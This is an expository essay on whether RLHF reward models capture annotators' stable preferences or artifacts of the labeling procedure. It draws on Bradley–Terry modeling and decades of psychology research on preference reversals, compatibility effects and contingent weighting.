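# Do reward models learn human preferences or artifacts of the labeling procedure?

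## How preference labels become a reward model, and what procedure invariance requires

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number rating how good the response is. Developers train it on preference labels, which are recorded human judgments such as "A is better than B" or "5 out of 7". They then use its scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and gives chat assistants much of their tone and format.

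Developers ask annotators, the people who supply the labels, for judgments in different ways. One developer asks them to pick the better of two responses, while another asks for a score on a five-point scale. Psychologists have found since the late 1960s that people can rank the same options differently when the form of the question changes. If annotators do the same, a reward model's scores partly reflect the labeling procedure, which is everything about how developers ask for a judgment, including the response format (a choice, a rating or a price), wording, layout, order, time limit and instructions.

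### From one labeled pair to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now also use other kinds of training, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They use RLHF mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

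Labels can also affect models outside the project that commissioned them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing open reward model and takes only the prompts, not the labels, from a well-known set of human comparisons. The procedure that produced the reward model's labels therefore shapes a language model whose developers did not choose that procedure.

A running example comes from Lambert, who prints two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Response A is a plan with headings, a list of things to do tonight, some daily habits and a note on when to see a clinician. Response B is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine before bed, and a dark, quiet room. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees both and picks one. If the annotator picks A, the dataset records the prompt, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.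 Many developers ask for a graded answer, from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that they have often reduced the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports teams. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

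P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the network currently gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.0, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 0.75. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of value.

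Training lowers a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the label. The loss is 0.29 if the annotator picks A, as predicted, and 1.39 if the annotator picks B. Each label pushes the gap up or down, and the push is larger when the formula gave the label a lower probability: 0.25 upward for a vote for A and 0.75 downward for a vote for B. With 75 votes for A and 25 for B, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.1, so the share of votes determines the gap between the two scores.

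Preference datasets rarely contain many votes on the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a public leaderboard used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a typical reward-model dataset compares each response with only one other, once. A reward model can still learn from such sparse data because it computes scores from features of the text, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar texts. If annotators across thousands of pairs favor headings, a new response with headings will score higher. A bias from the labeling procedure could spread the same way if it correlated with some feature of the text.

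The main alternative to comparing responses is to rate each one on an absolute scale. The reward model is then trained by ordinary regression, where the loss for a response with rating s and model score r is (r − s)². If four annotators give A ratings of 4, 5, 3 and 4, the loss is smallest when r is their mean, 4.0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models this way to predict five ratings at once, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores are in the units of the annotators' scale.

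### The assumption behind both kinds of training

Sun and colleagues list the assumptions a developer must make for the Bradley–Terry formula to describe annotators. Every response has a fixed value, and an annotator compares two responses after adding a personal deviation to each value. The difference between the deviations follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Regression requires a similar assumption, that a rating equals a fixed value plus an error that averages out to zero. Both methods therefore assume that each person has an order over the responses and that the label reports that order with random error. Such an order, assumed to be stable and to cause the answers, is called a latent preference.

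In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether RLHF data contain genuine preferences. They think the assumption is reasonable when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, their views persist over time, and the interface does not distort their answers. They expect many RLHF tasks to meet these conditions, especially those where one response is clearly better. They are much less confident about value-laden questions, such as political neutrality or emotional support, where an annotator may never have formed a view.

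### Procedure invariance

If a latent preference order exists, equivalent ways of eliciting it should yield the same order. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) call this condition procedure invariance in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988. They compare it to physical measurement, where a pan balance and any other sound method of weighing should agree on which of two objects is heavier.

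To put it formally, let M be a set of equivalent response formats, and let ≽ₘ be the order over responses that format m recovers from one person. Procedure invariance holds for that person if, for every two formats m and n in M and every two responses A and B,

A ≽ₘ B if and only if A ≽ₙ B.

A person's answers can vary from one occasion to the next, so each procedure's ranking has to be defined over repeated answers. Comparisons rank A above B if the person would pick A more than half the time, and ratings rank A above B if A's average rating is higher. Under the latent-preference assumption, the response with the higher value wins most comparisons and gets the higher average rating, as long as error affects both responses alike and the rating scale rises with value and is fine enough to separate them. The two rankings must then agree, so an annotator who reliably picks A but reliably rates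 B higher is a counterexample to the assumption the developer relied on in training. Psychologists call a systematic case of this a preference reversal, and they have produced many in the laboratory, mostly with gambles and consumer goods.

Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a reversal, because a five-point scale is coarse and a comparison can separate responses with the same rating without contradicting that rating.

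Procedure invariance is easy to confuse with description invariance. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of the psychological research, defines description invariance as the condition that preference should not depend on how someone describes the options. Suppose the annotation screen shows a fact-checker's note beside response A. Changing the note from "nine of ten claims correct" to "one of ten claims wrong" tests description invariance, while keeping the note and asking for a score instead of a choice tests procedure invariance. Rewriting response A in plainer words tests neither, because the wording is part of what the annotator judges and changing it creates a new option.

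### Which formats count as equivalent

The definition depends on what belongs in the set M, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish the scale on which people answer from whether they see the options jointly or one at a time. The two often change together. Going from "which is better?" to "rate this response from 1 to 7" may change only the scale if both responses stay on the screen. If the annotator now sees one response alone, the scale and the presentation both change.

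Annotators may rate a response differently when they see it alone, because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Hsee and colleagues report that people who saw two job candidates together offered one of them a higher salary, while people who saw only one candidate each offered more to the other. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging a figure such as "has written 70 programs" without a second figure to compare it with. Similarly, an annotator who sees only the one-sentence sleep answer may find it complete, but seeing it beside the plan makes it obvious that it omits when to see a clinician. Because the comparison adds information, an annotator whose tastes never change could choose A over B and still have rated B higher when seeing each alone.

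*On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A*, an analysis of such reversals in consumer behavior, politics and law, describes the conclusion that comparisons are simply the better instrument as "far too simple". Caution makes sense for AI responses too, because users usually see one answer at a time, and a difference that stands out side by side may not matter to them.

Under a strict reading, therefore, two formats are equivalent only if they give the annotator the same information. Wang and colleagues' data come close to meeting this standard, since their annotators had both responses available, scored each one, and then said which was better and by how much. A disagreement between comparisons and isolated ratings does not violate procedure invariance under this reading.

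Developers often treat the formats as interchangeable. Lambert describes a common way to make comparison data out of ratings, which is to pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Anyone who does this relies on procedure invariance across the formats that the strict reading keeps apart. Wang and colleagues tried such conversions in early experiments and got weaker Bradley–Terry models than they got from real comparisons. They suspect that rating responses individually gives annotators different expectations. Ties on a coarse scale could also account for some of the loss. The practical reading seems more useful for judging reward models, as long as one still considers that results may differ because the formats carry different information.

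### Four ways to get the same labels

Suppose 100 annotators each compare the two sleep answers once, and 75 pick the plan. Bradley–Terry training on those labels gives the plan a reward 1.1 higher than the other answer's, regardless of how the 75 votes came about.

They could come from random error around a shared preference. Perhaps all 100 people mildly prefer the plan but waver, picking it three times in four. This variation has no consistent direction, so it averages out. If each person were asked twenty times, nearly everyone would pick the plan more often than not. People certainly do waver to some extent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged pairs of responses again in a second session favored the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

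The annotators may also really disagree. Seventy-five want a plan and 25 want a sentence, and each would say so every time, in any format. Further labels would only confirm the split. The formula cannot distinguish this from wavering. Sun and colleagues derive it from annotators who differ from one another but each decide without randomness, and they point out that randomness within the comparison itself leads to the same equation. The distinction still matters when developers decide which data to use. Wang and colleagues left out of training the 22% of samples on which annotators' conflicting preferences averaged out to zero, because they considered such labels low in confidence. That removes noise if the conflict was random error, but if the annotators really disagreed, it removes the cases in which people want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotators may also interpret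 the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. These annotators have answered different questions and might have agreed on either one.

A procedural artifact is a systematic part of the labels that would change under an equivalent procedure. Suppose the screen always showed the plan on the right, and 20 undecided annotators chose it because of its position. Swapping the sides would reduce the plan's votes from 75 to 55. Repeating the question with the same layout would not reveal this effect, because the same people would lean the same way. Wang and colleagues found a small imbalance that may be such an artifact: annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The imbalance could also have arisen because stronger language models wrote more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs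 in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

The last possibility is a constructed preference, which the annotator forms while answering rather than recalls. None of the 100 annotators had a view on how long sleep advice should be. When they saw the two responses side by side, the extra items in the plan caught their attention, and 75 chose it. If they had scored the plan alone, the effort of reading it might have mattered more, and it might have scored below the single sentence. This looks the same as an artifact in the dataset, and it includes one by the definition above, since the labels change with the format. But these annotators had no preference before they answered, whereas some of the 20 torn annotators may have had a slight one that the screen layout covered up. We can't tell which explanation is right from one flip between formats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest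 looking for other signs of a settled preference, such as the same answer weeks later or answers that predict what the person actually chooses. They also treat a constructed preference as weak evidence of what someone cares about, but as better evidence than a non-attitude, which is an answer from a person who has no preference and only wants to finish the task.

Three views of preference labels differ over which of these cases is the normal one. On the constructive view, which Slovic defends, the labeling procedure often helps create the preference, so there may be no earlier preference order for the label to measure. On the latent-preference view, a stable order underlies the labels, and error and artifacts are measurement faults that better methods can reduce. On the judgment view, a label is an assessment made for a purpose, and its quality depends on how well the annotator applied the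 intended standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a starting point for this view by describing labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure.

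## The view that the procedure helps construct the preference

Slovic begins the case for constructed preferences with a story about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler retell to illustrate three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which illustrates the view that people have values in the way they have a body temperature, and report them with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which illustrates the view that people know their values outright, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He illustrates the view that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, which Slovic thinks the experiments support best.

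The claim doesn't extend to easy choices, since nobody needs to construct a preference for ten dollars over five. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, writes that people "do not always have well-defined values", and Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. On this view, people facing a hard choice use whatever method makes it manageable. They may start from a number in front of them and adjust it, choose by the most important attribute, ignore features the options share, or look for a reason they could give to someone else. Different questions prompt different methods, so one person's answers can conflict.

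### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed in 1968 that people judging simple gambles relied on different information depending on what they had to report. The probabilities of winning and losing most influenced their choices and attractiveness ratings, while the dollar amounts most influenced the prices they named. It should then be possible to design two gambles so that the same person chooses one but puts a higher price on the other.

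Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this prediction with pairs like the following:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, where the gambling was imaginary, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the riskier bet. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. Indifference does not explain this well, because the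 students also marked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their preferences were just as strong when they later reversed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random error could produce the pattern. Suppose that each person has one true order for a pair and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers the safer bet. Let a be the share of cases in which the safer bet wins both times, and d the share in which the riskier bet does. Let b be the share in which people choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then

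p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side can never exceed 0.25, its value at p = 0.5. Their three experiments give values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of p fits. Even at p = 0.5, the model requires b and c to be equal, but in the first experiment they were 42.5% and 3.1%. This rules out slips that are equally likely in both directions, but not errors that are larger for some bets than for others, an idea that later defenders of stable preferences have used.

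In the last of the three experiments, 14 men played the bets for money. Each answered every question three times, and before the final answer the experimenter reminded him of his earlier ones and urged him to reconsider. Eleven of the 14 still reversed on at least some pairs. The transcript of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student shows that all three times he chose a 35/36 chance to win 400 points over an 11/36 chance to win 1,600. Yet he priced the riskier bet higher each time, at 500, then 650, then 550 points, compared with 400 for the safer bet.

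The experimenter then tried to persuade all eleven to change their answers. Six changed something after a little prompting. Three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them. With the student's last prices, for instance, a trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that one back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the trader could start again. Two of the eleven refused to change, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. Someone who believes in stable preferences can point to the nine who changed, since people who correct an answer seem to recognize a mistake. But the experimenter had pushed increasingly hard for consistency, so the corrected answers may have been constructed too. One participant explained that his assessment of the riskier bet had changed "because it wasn't being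 compared with something".

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same behavior in real gamblers when they repeated the work with patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who played with chips worth 25 cents each. For one pair of bets, Slovic reports that the patrons chose the two about equally often, but about 88% put a higher selling price on the riskier one, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. A patron's choice therefore gave almost no indication of which bet he or she would price higher.

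Economists saw these results as a threat because standard theory assumes that people choose what they most prefer. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added monetary incentives and controlled for the order of the tasks and participants' earlier winnings. They also let people say they were indifferent, checked whether sellers were bargaining instead of stating what a bet was worth to them, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, reversals remained common. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participant,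 which in one study lowered the rate somewhat. Two teams eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and those results are important to the case for stable preferences.

### Circular preferences or conflicting procedures

A reversal does not by itself prove that choosing and pricing measure different things. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the riskier one but puts a higher price on the riskier one. If he considers each bet exactly as good as the price he gave it, and prefers more money to less, then his preferences are circular, because his prices imply that he also prefers the riskier bet to the safer one. Such preferences would be strange, but they could be stable, and he could be reporting them accurately both when choosing and when pricing. Some economists responded to the reversals with theories that allow circular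 preferences.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell the explanations apart. They added a fixed sum of money to each pair and asked people to choose between that sum and each bet. The informative cases are those where the sum lies between the two prices a person gave. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one but prices them at $3.50 and $6, and the fixed sum is $5. The two extra choices then identify the source of the reversal:

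| $5 or the riskier bet? | $5 or the safer bet? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the bet | $5 | the choices themselves are circular |
| $5 | $5 | the price for the riskier bet was too high |
| the bet | the bet | the price for the safer bet was too low |
| $5 | the bet | both prices were off |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only about 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing the riskier bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" means only that the price was too high to be consistent with the person's choices. Slovic stresses that the term does not imply that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake.

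### Why prizes weigh more in prices

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman favor an explanation called scale compatibility, in which an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Take a pair of bets that Tversky describes, an 8/9 chance to win $4 and a 1/9 chance to win $40. Someone who has to price a bet needs an answer in dollars, and the prize is already in dollars, so the simplest method is to start from the prize and lower it to allow for the chance of winning nothing. Converting a probability into dollars is harder, and people tend to adjust too little. This hardly matters for the $4 bet, because its average payout is $3.56. The $40 bet pays $4.44 on average, so a person who starts at $40 has to make a much larger adjustment and will probably stop too soon. People choosing between the bets don't have to name a dollar figure, so the prize loses this extra weight. In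 one study, 71% of people chose the $4 bet and 67% priced the $40 bet higher.

If this is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not cash. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) offered 248 students some bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as a week's pass to the local movie theaters or dinner at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with cash to 24% with the other prizes. The researchers did not expect reversals to disappear, since people can still put a dollar value on a dinner, with some difficulty.

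Reversals should also occur without gambling, as long as the options include sums of money. The same researchers asked 169 students about delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. The students chose the earlier payment 74% of the time. When they stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept for each option, they valued the earlier payment more highly only 25% of the time. Reversals in the predicted direction made up 52% of the responses, compared with 3% in the other direction.

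Schkade and Johnson, whose work Slovic reviews, used a computer display that recorded how long people spent on each part of a bet. People spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing bets than when choosing between them. The difference was clear when people's preferences reversed between the two tasks, and small otherwise.

Another experiment complicates the implications of compatibility. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve large American companies: its 1986 market value in billions of dollars and its 1987 profit rank. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so their answers should have put the companies in the same order. But the 1986 value accounted for 64% of the combined weight of the two facts in the dollar group's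 predictions and 32% in the rank group's. When the two facts favored different companies, the dollar group placed the company with the higher 1986 value first 72% of the time, and the rank group did so 39% of the time.

These students were judging a fact rather than expressing a preference. The companies had a real order by market value in 1987, so when the two formats gave different orders, at least one was wrong. Compatibility can therefore distort people's reports about something that exists independently of the question. Its presence in the pricing of bets is consistent with both the constructive view and the view that people have a preference but the pricing question distorts their report of it.

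### Why the most important attribute weighs more in choices

A second line of research began with an old philosophical puzzle about how to choose between equally good things. In work Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally valuable, then chose between them in a later session. The options included baseball players, described by batting average and home runs, and typists, described by speed and accuracy. People tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist. If the options had really been equal, the choices should have split evenly.

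Tversky, Sattath and Slovic turned this into a general hypothesis, the prominence effect: the more important attribute gets more weight in choosing than in matching. Matching means filling in a missing value so that two options become equally attractive. One of their problems concerned traffic deaths in Israel, where about 600 people died on the roads each year. Respondents compared two safety programs:

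| | Expected casualties per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program X | 500 | $55 million |
| Program Y | 570 | $12 million |

Program X costs $43 million more than program Y and prevents 70 more casualties, which comes to about $614,000 for each additional casualty prevented. When people chose directly, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million for the cost of X, for example, should favor Y at X's real cost of $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X. Different people did the two tasks, so the result does not show any one person reversing. Still, a gap of 63 percentage points is very large for groups that differed only in how they were asked.

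The proposed explanation is that people reason differently in the two tasks. They can make a choice with a simple rule, such as "take the program that saves more lives," which is easy to apply and to defend to others. That rule can't fill in a missing cost, because the answer has to be a number, so respondents have to think about how much money a life is worth. Researchers later called this strategy compatibility, because people tend to use a strategy that matches the question, reasoning qualitatively about a qualitative question and weighing amounts for a quantitative one.

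People may especially need a good reason for their choice when the options are morally loaded. Slovic reports an experiment by Irwin and colleagues in which people considered cleaner air and a computer upgrade. As the researchers had predicted, many respondents (41%) chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the upgrade. Choosing calls for reasons, and the reasons for clean air sound nobler, whereas setting a cash value brings to mind the familiar prices of computers.

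Slovic and colleagues found both effects in a single experiment. Two hundred people evaluated twelve pairs of bets, each with a safer and a riskier bet. Each person chose between the bets in each pair, priced them, and filled in either missing probabilities or missing prizes.

| Task | Answers favoring the safer bet |
|---|---|
| Choose between the bets | 76% |
| Fill in a missing probability | 73% |
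| Fill in a missing prize | 49% |
| Price each bet | 37% |

Under procedure invariance the four figures would be equal. Compatibility explains the gap between the two matching tasks, since people give more weight to whichever attribute they answer with, probability or prize. But compatibility alone would put choice between the two, because a choice is on neither scale, and choice came out slightly above both. Slovic and colleagues concluded that prominence also contributed, with people treating the chance of winning as more important than the size of the prize. They had previously seen no reason to assume this and added it to the explanation after seeing the data, although earlier findings that probabilities dominate ratings of bets support it.

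None of these tasks is an absolute rating, but Fischer and Hawkins tested ratings in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). Participants were most likely to favor the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option, and least likely when matching or stating an equivalent sum of money. Ratings fell in between. This suggests that a graded comparison, such as "A much better", should behave like a plain choice, and that a rating should give somewhat less weight to the most important attribute. If so, the gap between comparisons and ratings should be much smaller than the 63 points in the highway problem.

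Fischer and other colleagues proposed a different explanation in 1999, the task-goal account. In this account, the prominence effect depends on the purpose of the task and not on whether the answer is a number. Someone choosing between two options is trying to tell them apart, and the most important attribute is an obvious place to look for a decisive difference. Someone matching two options is trying to make them equal, which requires attention to what each one gives up. The two explanations make different predictions about a task in which people make a series of choices to find the point where two options are equal. Strategy compatibility predicts a strong prominence effect because each answer is qualitative, while the task-goal account predicts a weak one because the purpose is to equate the options. The task-goal account also implies that labeling instructions could matter even if the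 buttons stay the same. Labelers told to "find the decisive difference between these responses" may choose differently from labelers told to "weigh up the strengths of both."

### When an attribute means little on its own

Compatibility and prominence can operate when both options are shown together. Hsee and colleagues use evaluability to explain why preferences reverse when people see the options one at a time instead. In their example of the two job candidates, a grade average is easy to judge on its own, but the number of computer programs a candidate has written is not.

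A person who sees one candidate alone therefore relies mostly on the grades. When a candidate who has written 70 programs is compared with one who has written 10, the advantage is obvious, and the ranking can reverse if the candidate with more programs has the lower grades.

The delayed-payment experiment suggests that presenting options separately is not enough to cause preference reversals. Slovic and colleagues repeated it with 184 new students, who rated the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. People had priced the payments one at a time, so if judging options singly had caused the earlier reversals, single ratings should have caused them too. But students chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time, and only 11% of the responses were reversals. Amounts of money and numbers of years are easy to judge on their own, so evaluability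 would also predict little difference between the choices and the single ratings.

An annotator can tell from one AI response that it is rude or badly organized. Omissions, like the one in the single-sentence sleep answer, and smoothly worded factual errors are harder to notice without a second response. Annotators may therefore give more weight to tone and clarity when they rate responses separately, and more to completeness and accuracy when they compare them.

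### Contingent weighting

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic put these effects into a family of models called contingent weighting. In the simplest version, the value of an option x under response format m is

Vₘ(x) = Σₖ wₖ(m) · vₖ(x)

where vₖ(x) is how good the option is on attribute k, and wₖ(m) is the weight that attribute gets in format m. The scores on the attributes stay fixed, while the weights can change with the format.

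Suppose an annotator considers two responses. Response A scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for readability, and response B scores 6 and 8. When choosing, the annotator concentrates on accuracy, the more important attribute, and gives it a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for readability:

- A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1
- B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6

The annotator picks A. When rating the responses, the same annotator gives the attributes equal weight:

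- A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5
- B: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.0

B now gets the higher rating, but the annotator made no mistake either time. They read both responses correctly, judged each attribute the same way both times, and would give the same two answers tomorrow. The responses tie at 6.8 when accuracy has a weight of 0.6. A scores higher if the weight is above that, and B scores higher if it is below.

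The same model reproduces the reversals with bets if people multiply probability by payoff, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. A bet with probability P of winning prize X then has the value log P + w(m) · log X, where w(m) is the weight on the prize. In Tversky's pair, the $4 bet has the higher value whenever w(m) is below log 8 / log 10, or about 0.90. Suppose w(m) is 0.8 in choice and 1.0 in pricing. The cash equivalent of the $4 bet then rises only from $3.45 in choice to $3.56 in pricing, while that of the $40 bet rises from $2.57 to $4.44. A modest change in one weight is enough to make people overprice the riskier bet while barely changing their price for the safer one, which is the pattern Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman observed. When they estimated the weights separately for 179 people, 87% gave the prize more weight in pricing than in choice.

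Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) offer another model of these results, having collected ratings and prices that contingent weighting could not fit. They suggest that people keep the same subjective values but combine them differently, in some conditions adding probability and payoff when rating and multiplying them when pricing. In both models, the response format affects how people combine the attributes.

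Someone who believes in stable preferences could accept the whole formula and say that the annotator has a true weight on accuracy, perhaps 0.65, which comparisons push up and ratings push down. On the constructive view, no such weight exists until the annotator has to answer a question that requires one. Both views predict the same reversal, so reversals alone cannot show which is right. The constructive view gets some support from the fact that no format is obviously neutral, since choosing has its own bias toward the prominent attribute. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that designers of surveys that put a value on the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Developers who took this advice would choose a labeling procedure for reasons they could defend, instead of looking for one that has no effect on the preferences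 it records.

### From gambles to AI responses

The participants in these experiments did not judge AI responses, so the argument applies to reward models only if three more assumptions hold. First, annotators have no settled way to trade off attributes such as accuracy and readability. Second, the labeling formats that developers use change how much weight annotators give each attribute. Third, the responses being compared are close enough in overall quality, and differ enough in their strengths, that changing those weights changes the label.

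For many prompts, annotators plausibly have no settled view of how much of one attribute they would trade for another. A response has many attributes, and the annotator did not ask the question and will rarely be affected by the answer. Few people have had to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a clearer explanation of a tax rule.

It is less certain whether the formats shift the weights. The most dramatic laboratory results come from pricing and matching, and annotators do neither. Almost nothing in an ordinary response is on a seven-point scale, so scale compatibility should have little effect on ratings, and ratings agreed well with choices in the delayed-payment experiment. But if the screen shows that a fact-checker confirmed nine of ten claims, an annotator rating the response out of ten could easily start from nine. Prominence and evaluability seem more likely to matter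 in routine labeling. Prominence could matter because comparisons encourage annotators to look for a decisive reason, and evaluability because annotators may rate each response in isolation.

The weakest step is the assumption about the responses. The classic reversals come from options that experimenters built to have conflicting attributes. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with similar average values, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger payoff. Of the 49 pairs in their second experiment, the one that produced the most reversals gave the riskier bet both a larger loss and a much larger prize, and 40 of 66 people reversed on it. They acknowledge that people's shortcuts may work well in ordinary life, because the world "is not designed to take advantage of" them.

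Pairs of AI responses often have no such conflict. If response B scored 6 for accuracy and 4 for readability, A would win under any positive weights. Even with a conflict, the same response wins in both formats if its advantage on one attribute is large enough. If A scored 10 for accuracy and B kept its original scores, A would win by 8.5 to 6.6 in choice and by 7.5 to 7.0 in rating. A response that misunderstands the question is likely to be worse in most respects, so annotators would probably reject it in any format. The reversal rates of 40% to 50% among carefully matched bets are therefore little guide to how often labels would flip in a preference dataset. To measure that, researchers would have to present pairs from such a dataset in more than one format.

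The conflicting pairs may still have a disproportionate effect on the reward model. When one response is better in every respect, the reward model can learn from a consistent annotator's choice that accuracy and readability are both good, but not how much of one to give up for the other. It has to learn that tradeoff from pairs like the two sleep answers, where the plan is more complete and the single sentence is quicker to read. If annotators give completeness more weight when comparing responses than when rating them, a reward model trained on comparisons will favor longer plans, and training a language model with it will push the language model to write such plans even for people who wanted one sentence.

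## The view that a stable preference lies behind the labels

People who believe in stable preferences can accept all of these reversals. A bathroom scale may show a different weight on carpet than on tile, but the person standing on it weighs the same on both. To make the same case for preferences, they need evidence that something stays the same when the answers change.

### Adding in one format and multiplying in another

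The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues theorize that people place the same value on each attribute when rating as when pricing, and that only the rule for combining the values changes.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, asked about 160 students to judge 36 gambles mixed in with many others. Some students rated how attractive each gamble was, from 0 to 80, and others named the most they would pay to play it. The researchers then estimated how much each prize and each chance of winning counted for the students, using one set of estimates for both tasks. For two of the gambles, those estimates work out as follows:

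| | 94% chance of $3 | 5% chance of $56.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 1.54 | 11.67 |
| Value of the chance | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Added (chance × 20.86 + prize) | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Multiplied (chance × prize) | 1.45 | 2.22 |
| Average rating | 55 | 42 |
| Average price | $2.03 | $3.12 |

The factor of 20.86 puts chances and prizes on a common scale. When people add the two, a gamble with a high chance of winning a tiny prize can still get a high score, but when they multiply them, it gets a low one. The two rules rank the gambles differently, and the students' ratings and prices differed in the same way.

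The researchers inferred the rules from how the size of the prize and the chance of winning together affected people's answers. If people add the two, a bigger prize should raise their answer by the same amount whatever the chance of winning. If they multiply, a bigger prize should raise it more when the chance is higher. The ratings fit adding, and the prices fit multiplying. The fitted model explained at least 98.6% of the variation in the average answers.

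Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, had 48 students judge the same gambles in four formats: ratings, buying prices, selling prices and graded comparisons. When each format had its own set of values, the unexplained shares of variation in the four formats added up to 7%. Forcing all four to share one set raised the total only to 9%. For gambles that could only lose money, the total rose from 12% to 18%, so the case for shared values is weaker there.

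*Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (Mellers, Weber and colleagues, 1995) extended the argument to apartments, which involve no gambling. The attribute people considered more important had a greater effect on their choices than on their ratings. In the expanded theory, people can change either the rule or the weights between tasks, while the underlying values stay constant.

The same could happen with AI responses. Suppose an annotator rates response A 9 for accuracy and 3 for readability, and response B 6 for accuracy and 5 for readability. Adding the scores puts A ahead, 12 to 11. Multiplying them, which makes accuracy count for less when a response is hard to read, puts B ahead, 30 to 27. The annotator has stable opinions about accuracy and readability but prefers a different response under each rule.

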